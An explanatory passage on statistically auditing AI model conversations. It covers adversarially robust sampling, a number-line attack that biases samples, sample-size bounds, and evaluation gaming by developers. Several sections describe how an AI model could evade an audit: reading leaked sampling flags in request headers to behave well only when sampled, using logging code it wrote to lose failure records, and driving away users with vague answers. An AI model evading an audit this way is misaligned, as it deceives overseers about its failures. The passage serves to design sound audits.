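*Reservoir sampling* keeps exactly k conversations, which suits an auditor with limited storage who doesn't know how much traffic to expect. The auditor stores the first k. When a later conversation, number i, arrives, it replaces a randomly chosen stored one with probability k/i. Each stored conversation is therefore deleted with probability 1/i, so an earlier conversation's chance of being in the sample falls from k/(i - 1) to k/i, the same as the new one's.

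Both methods give a representative sample if the traffic doesn't react to the selection. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, studied what happens if it does. In their setup, one party submits items one at a time, the sampler decides whether to keep each item, and the party learns the decision before it chooses the next item.

### The number-line attack

Suppose each item is a number between 0 and 1. The attacker starts with the whole range and always submits its midpoint. If the sampler keeps the number, the attacker continues in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half. Six rounds might go like this:

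| Round | Current range | Number submitted | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | No |
| 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | No |
| 3 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.125 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.1875 | No |
| 5 | 0.125 to 0.1875 | 0.15625 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.15625 to 0.1875 | 0.171875 | No |

Each new number is larger than everything the sampler has kept and smaller than everything it has rejected. When the attack ends, the kept numbers are therefore the smallest in the stream, regardless of how the coin flips came out. With a 1% sample, the sample's median is at the stream's 0.5th percentile instead of its 50th. This happens even though the coin flips are fair and every item has the same chance of selection.

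Reservoir sampling does little better. The attack makes every number the sampler stores smaller than every number it passes over, and the final sample is a subset of the stored numbers. With k = 10,000 and a million items, the sampler stores about 56,000 numbers, so the whole sample comes from roughly the lowest 6% of the stream.

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev call the attack theoretical, because each halving of the range takes another binary digit, so the numbers would have a million digits after a million rounds. They also give a version that needs fewer digits. It splits the range unevenly, so that the range shrinks only slightly when the sampler passes over a number, which is the common outcome. At a sampling rate of 1%, a million rounds then take about 81,000 binary digits, or 10 kilobytes. That is a lot for a sensor reading but not for a chatbot conversation, which can easily run to 2,000 words.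 The better reason not to worry is that an auditor is unlikely to ask what share of conversations encode a number below some threshold, and the attack works only if the auditor cares about a huge number of such questions.

### Why the number of questions matters

A question here is a property whose share of the traffic the auditor wants to estimate, such as whether the model gave medical advice. If there is only one question, feedback helps the model surprisingly little. Suppose the property is failure and the auditor samples each response with a probability of 1%, so that each sampled failure counts as 100 in the estimate. If a new failure is sampled, the estimated total rises by 99 more than the true total. Otherwise, the true total rises by 1 and the estimate stays the same. The average change in the estimate relative to the true total is 0.01 × 99 - 0.99 × 1 = 0.

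The model is thus like a gambler in a fair game. It can choose when to bet, by choosing when to fail, and it can stop while ahead, but it can't shift the odds in its favour. The difference between the estimated and true totals is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one. Standard inequalities for martingales show that this difference is rarely far from zero.

With many questions, the model can wait and see which estimates chance has already distorted, then concentrate on those. The auditor therefore needs a sample large enough for all the estimates to be right at once. For reservoir sampling, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that the estimate for one question misses by e or more with probability at most 2 × exp(-e²k/2). With M questions, the chance that any of them misses is at most M times as large. To keep this below an accepted risk q, the auditor needs a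 sample of

**k ≥ 2 × (ln M + ln(2/q)) / e²**

The sample grows only with the logarithm of M because the chance of error for each question falls exponentially with k. For Bernoulli sampling, the expected sample size must be at least 10 × (ln M + ln(4/q)) / e².

Suppose the auditor wants every estimate to be within five percentage points, with a 1% risk that any of them is not. The table compares these requirements with the sample that is enough if the auditor draws it after the log has closed:

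| Questions | Draw after the log closes | Reservoir sampling with feedback | Bernoulli sampling with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,060 | 4,239 | 23,966 |
| 1,000 | 2,442 | 9,765 | 51,597 |
| 1 million | 3,823 | 15,292 | 79,228 |

Feedback makes the required reservoir sample four times as large. The higher figures for Bernoulli sampling probably reflect a looser proof more than a real weakness in the method.

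The auditor has to count every question they might ask, including those that occur to them only when they read the sample. Suppose reviewers give each conversation 20 yes-or-no labels, and the auditor may ask about any combination in which each label is required, excluded or ignored. That makes 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, questions. A reservoir of 21,817 conversations is large enough for all of them.

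### The sharper bound

Alon and colleagues replaced the logarithm of M with a number that can be far smaller, the *Littlestone dimension* of the list of questions. It can be described with a guessing game. An opponent shows conversations one by one, and for each, a guesser must say whether the answer to a certain question from the list is yes or no, without knowing which question it is. After each guess, the opponent reveals the answer, and all the answers revealed so far must fit at least one question on the list. The dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on even the best guesser.

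For a million questions of the form "Does this conversation come from customer X?", the guesser can say no until the first mistake, which reveals the customer, so the dimension is 1, whereas ln M is 13.8. For the question "Is this number below b?", with any b between 0 and 1, the opponent can keep showing the midpoint of the remaining range and contradict every guess, so the dimension is infinite. This strategy is essentially the number-line attack.

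Alon and colleagues prove that, for a list with dimension d, a sample on the order of (d + ln(1/q))/e² is enough, and that this can't be improved in general for samplers that ignore the content of the items. If the dimension is infinite, no sampler can give the guarantee with a sample whose size stays fixed as the stream grows. Since d is never more than log2(M), this bound is at least as good as the earlier one, apart from constants. But its constant is unspecified, so an auditor who needs a specific sample size still has to use the formula with ln M.

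A margin of five points is too coarse for rare failures, but an auditor who only wants to catch them doesn't need to estimate their rate. If the auditor makes a separate random draw after each conversation ends, with a 1% chance of sampling it, the log can contain at least 500 failures and the sample none only if the first 500 all go unsampled. The chance of that is at most 0.99^500, or 0.66%, and nothing the model learns can raise it. The same bound covers 1,000 kinds of failure at once if it is limited to kinds that occur at least about 1,190 times. Alon and colleagues prove a similar result for lists with a finite dimension. The required sample grows roughly with 1/e instead of 1/e², where e is the smallest share of traffic that a failure must have for the auditor to be sure of catching it.

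### Keeping the selection secret

All these guarantees assume that a conversation is over before the model can learn whether the auditor has kept it. If the system decides at the start and the model can see the decision, the model can behave well only in the conversations that will be kept. Ordinary software for tracing requests can leak this decision, because it passes information about each request from one service to the next, usually in the headers of web requests. According to Google Cloud's documentation, this information can include whether the system sampled the request. If an auditor uses the same flag to select conversations, any tool that handles the request may be able to read it, including one the model wrote.

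Published statistics can also reveal which items the auditor sampled. Woodruff and Zhou describe an attack on a method that uses secret random signs to estimate the sum of the squares of many counts. The attacker sees only the running estimate. It adds one entry at a time, keeps the entry if the estimate jumps, and otherwise drops it. After n steps, the true value is at most n, but the estimate is on the order of n^1.5. A live dashboard of failure rates would leak similar information, because a rise right after a failure shows that the auditor sampled it.

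The simplest protection is to wait until the period is over to choose the sample. The auditor then closes the log, commits to it and uses a later beacon value to pick the sample, as with a fixed dataset. The model and its users may have influenced each other all month, but none of them could react to a selection that hadn't been made. The smaller samples in the table's first column are then enough.

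This requires storage for the whole log, and some users will ask the company to delete their conversations before the draw. The log should keep an empty entry for each deletion so the auditor can count them. If storing everything is too expensive, the auditor can select conversations as they end by applying a cryptographic function to a secret key and each conversation's number. The auditor commits to the key before the period starts and reveals it after the period ends. During the period, nobody else should be able to see which conversations were stored.

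Some audits must produce results before the end of the month, for instance because the developer must fix dangerous failures immediately. The auditor can then use one sample for repairs and a separate, secret sample for the final estimate. If interim figures have to come from the same sample as the final estimate, adding random noise helps. Woodruff and Zhou survey methods that do this with *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about any single part of the hidden data. Here the hidden data are the algorithm's own random choices. Reservoir sampling can also keep the estimates accurate throughout the period, though this requires a slightly larger sample.

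### Missing records and missing conversations

A secret or delayed draw gives a representative sample of the log, but the log may not accurately reflect what the model did. Suppose a model fails in 50,000 of a million conversations, and a fault in the logging code, perhaps code the model wrote, loses the records of 40,000 of those failures. The failure rate in the log is then 1.04% instead of 5%. As with other committed data, the auditor needs an independent count of the records to notice that some are missing.

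Couteau and colleagues treat recorded chatbot conversations as independent samples of real use, but acknowledge that this is very hard to guarantee when collecting real data. They consider the assumption reasonable when the auditor collects the data directly at its source, for instance if all uses of a model are publicly observable.

An independent count can't include conversations that never took place. If a tenth of a model's traffic consists of medical questions, and it answers half of them badly and everything else well, its failure rate is 5%. If its answers are so vague that most of these users give up, medical questions may drop to 1% of the traffic and the failure rate to 0.5%. A sample of 100 conversations then has a 61% chance of containing no failures. The log is complete and the estimate is correct for the remaining traffic, but the model still answers half of the medical questions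 badly.

To find such gaps, the auditor needs evidence from outside the log. The auditor can assign some new users at random to a different model and compare what the two groups ask about after a few weeks. The auditor can also test the model on opening questions that users wrote before it was deployed. Later messages in those conversations are less suitable because they respond to a different model's answers.

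### What a developer learns from repeated tests

Secrecy is harder to maintain when an evaluator tests a series of models from the same developer. Each draw may be secret until the developer submits the model, but the developer gradually learns from the results of each round what kinds of tasks to expect in the next, even if the evaluator never reuses a seed or prompt.

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. A task can be anything from a single prompt to a whole benchmark. The evaluator wants good performance on all tasks that matter to society, weighted by their importance, but knows only some of them. The developer may know others, for example from its private tests. The evaluator announces its scoring and sampling rules, the developer chooses a model, and then the evaluator draws the tasks.

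If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer does best by optimising for that set and ignoring the rest. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a private set, the developer does best by maximising its average score over all the tasks it thinks might come up. Truong and colleagues prove that society then loses at most 4BD. Here B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task, and D is the distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and the tasks' true importance, measured as the largest difference in probability for any set of tasks. If scores run from 0 to 1 and D is 0.1, the loss is at most 0.4, although a tighter version of the last step in the proof would lower that bound to 0.2.

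Random draws can thus encourage a developer to work on tasks the evaluator has never heard of, provided the developer believes they might be on the test. But a developer who correctly guesses that the evaluator knows only a narrow range of tasks has no reason to work on any others.

Beliefs also become more accurate over time. A score based on one task is very noisy, so evaluators use more, and each one tells the developer something about the evaluator's private set. In the version of the game that Truong and colleagues analyse, the developer starts with beliefs that match the tasks' true importance and updates them after every round. If there are N tasks in total and the developer has seen m draws, the draws it has seen carry a weight of m/(m + N) in its beliefs. The possible loss is at most 4B times this weight. The table shows the weight for 400 tasks, of which the evaluator can test 90.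 It also shows the typical error of the score, assuming that the model passes half of those 90 tasks:

| Tasks per round | Typical error of the score | Weight after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 0.2% | 2.4% | 33% |
| 8 | 17 points | 2.0% | 17% | 80% |
| 32 | 7 points | 7.4% | 44% | 94% |

The evaluator can stop this growth by changing what it tests. Truong and colleagues suggest looking for neglected kinds of tasks in users' incident reports and in systematic reviews of coverage. In their model, the evaluator moves a share r of the test's weight to newly discovered gaps in each round, which makes the developer's old observations out of date. If r is 10%, the weight levels off at the value it would otherwise reach after ten rounds, which is 44% for 32 tasks per round. The test also moves closer to what matters to society. Fresh questions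 of the same kinds don't stop the growth, because the developer's beliefs about those kinds remain correct.

The paper's bound for this case includes a remainder that doesn't shrink over time, because each correction is only approximate. In the paper's numerical check, the remainder was about 0.4, so the theorem guarantees little there and the simulations are more informative.

### The MMLU-Pro experiment

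Truong and colleagues built the simulation from the answers of 48 AI systems to 13,542 questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used a statistical model to describe the questions in terms of eight underlying skills. The simulation had a pool of 400 tasks, but the evaluator knew only the 90 that required none of four hidden skills. The simulated developer had a fixed amount of capacity to divide among the eight skills.

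In a single round under the random draw, a developer who knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best possible result. With a published set, the result stayed well below that, no matter how many of the 90 tasks the set contained. Over 200 rounds without corrections, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator used more tasks per round. With corrections, it rose at first and then fell. Testing many tasks while rarely adding new kinds gave the worst results, and Truong and colleagues note that many public benchmarks do this.

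The experiment supports the theory's logic but is weak evidence about real developers, because it did not involve training a language model and its simulated developer reacts to incentives exactly as the theory assumes. Even within the simulation, a formula for the best number of tasks per round was only a rough guide. When the evaluator corrected 1% of the test per round, the formula gave about 10 tasks, while the best number in the simulation was 3. At 10%, the formula gave about 12 and the best number was 34, though a wide range of values did almost as well.

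Evaluators may also find and add new tasks more slowly than the model requires. Truong and colleagues report that HELM, a collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 new benchmarks in five years, although researchers published hundreds every year. They also acknowledge that private tests are harder for the public to scrutinise. An evaluator can publish retired tasks, but this speeds up the developer's learning, so the evaluator should change the mix of tasks first.
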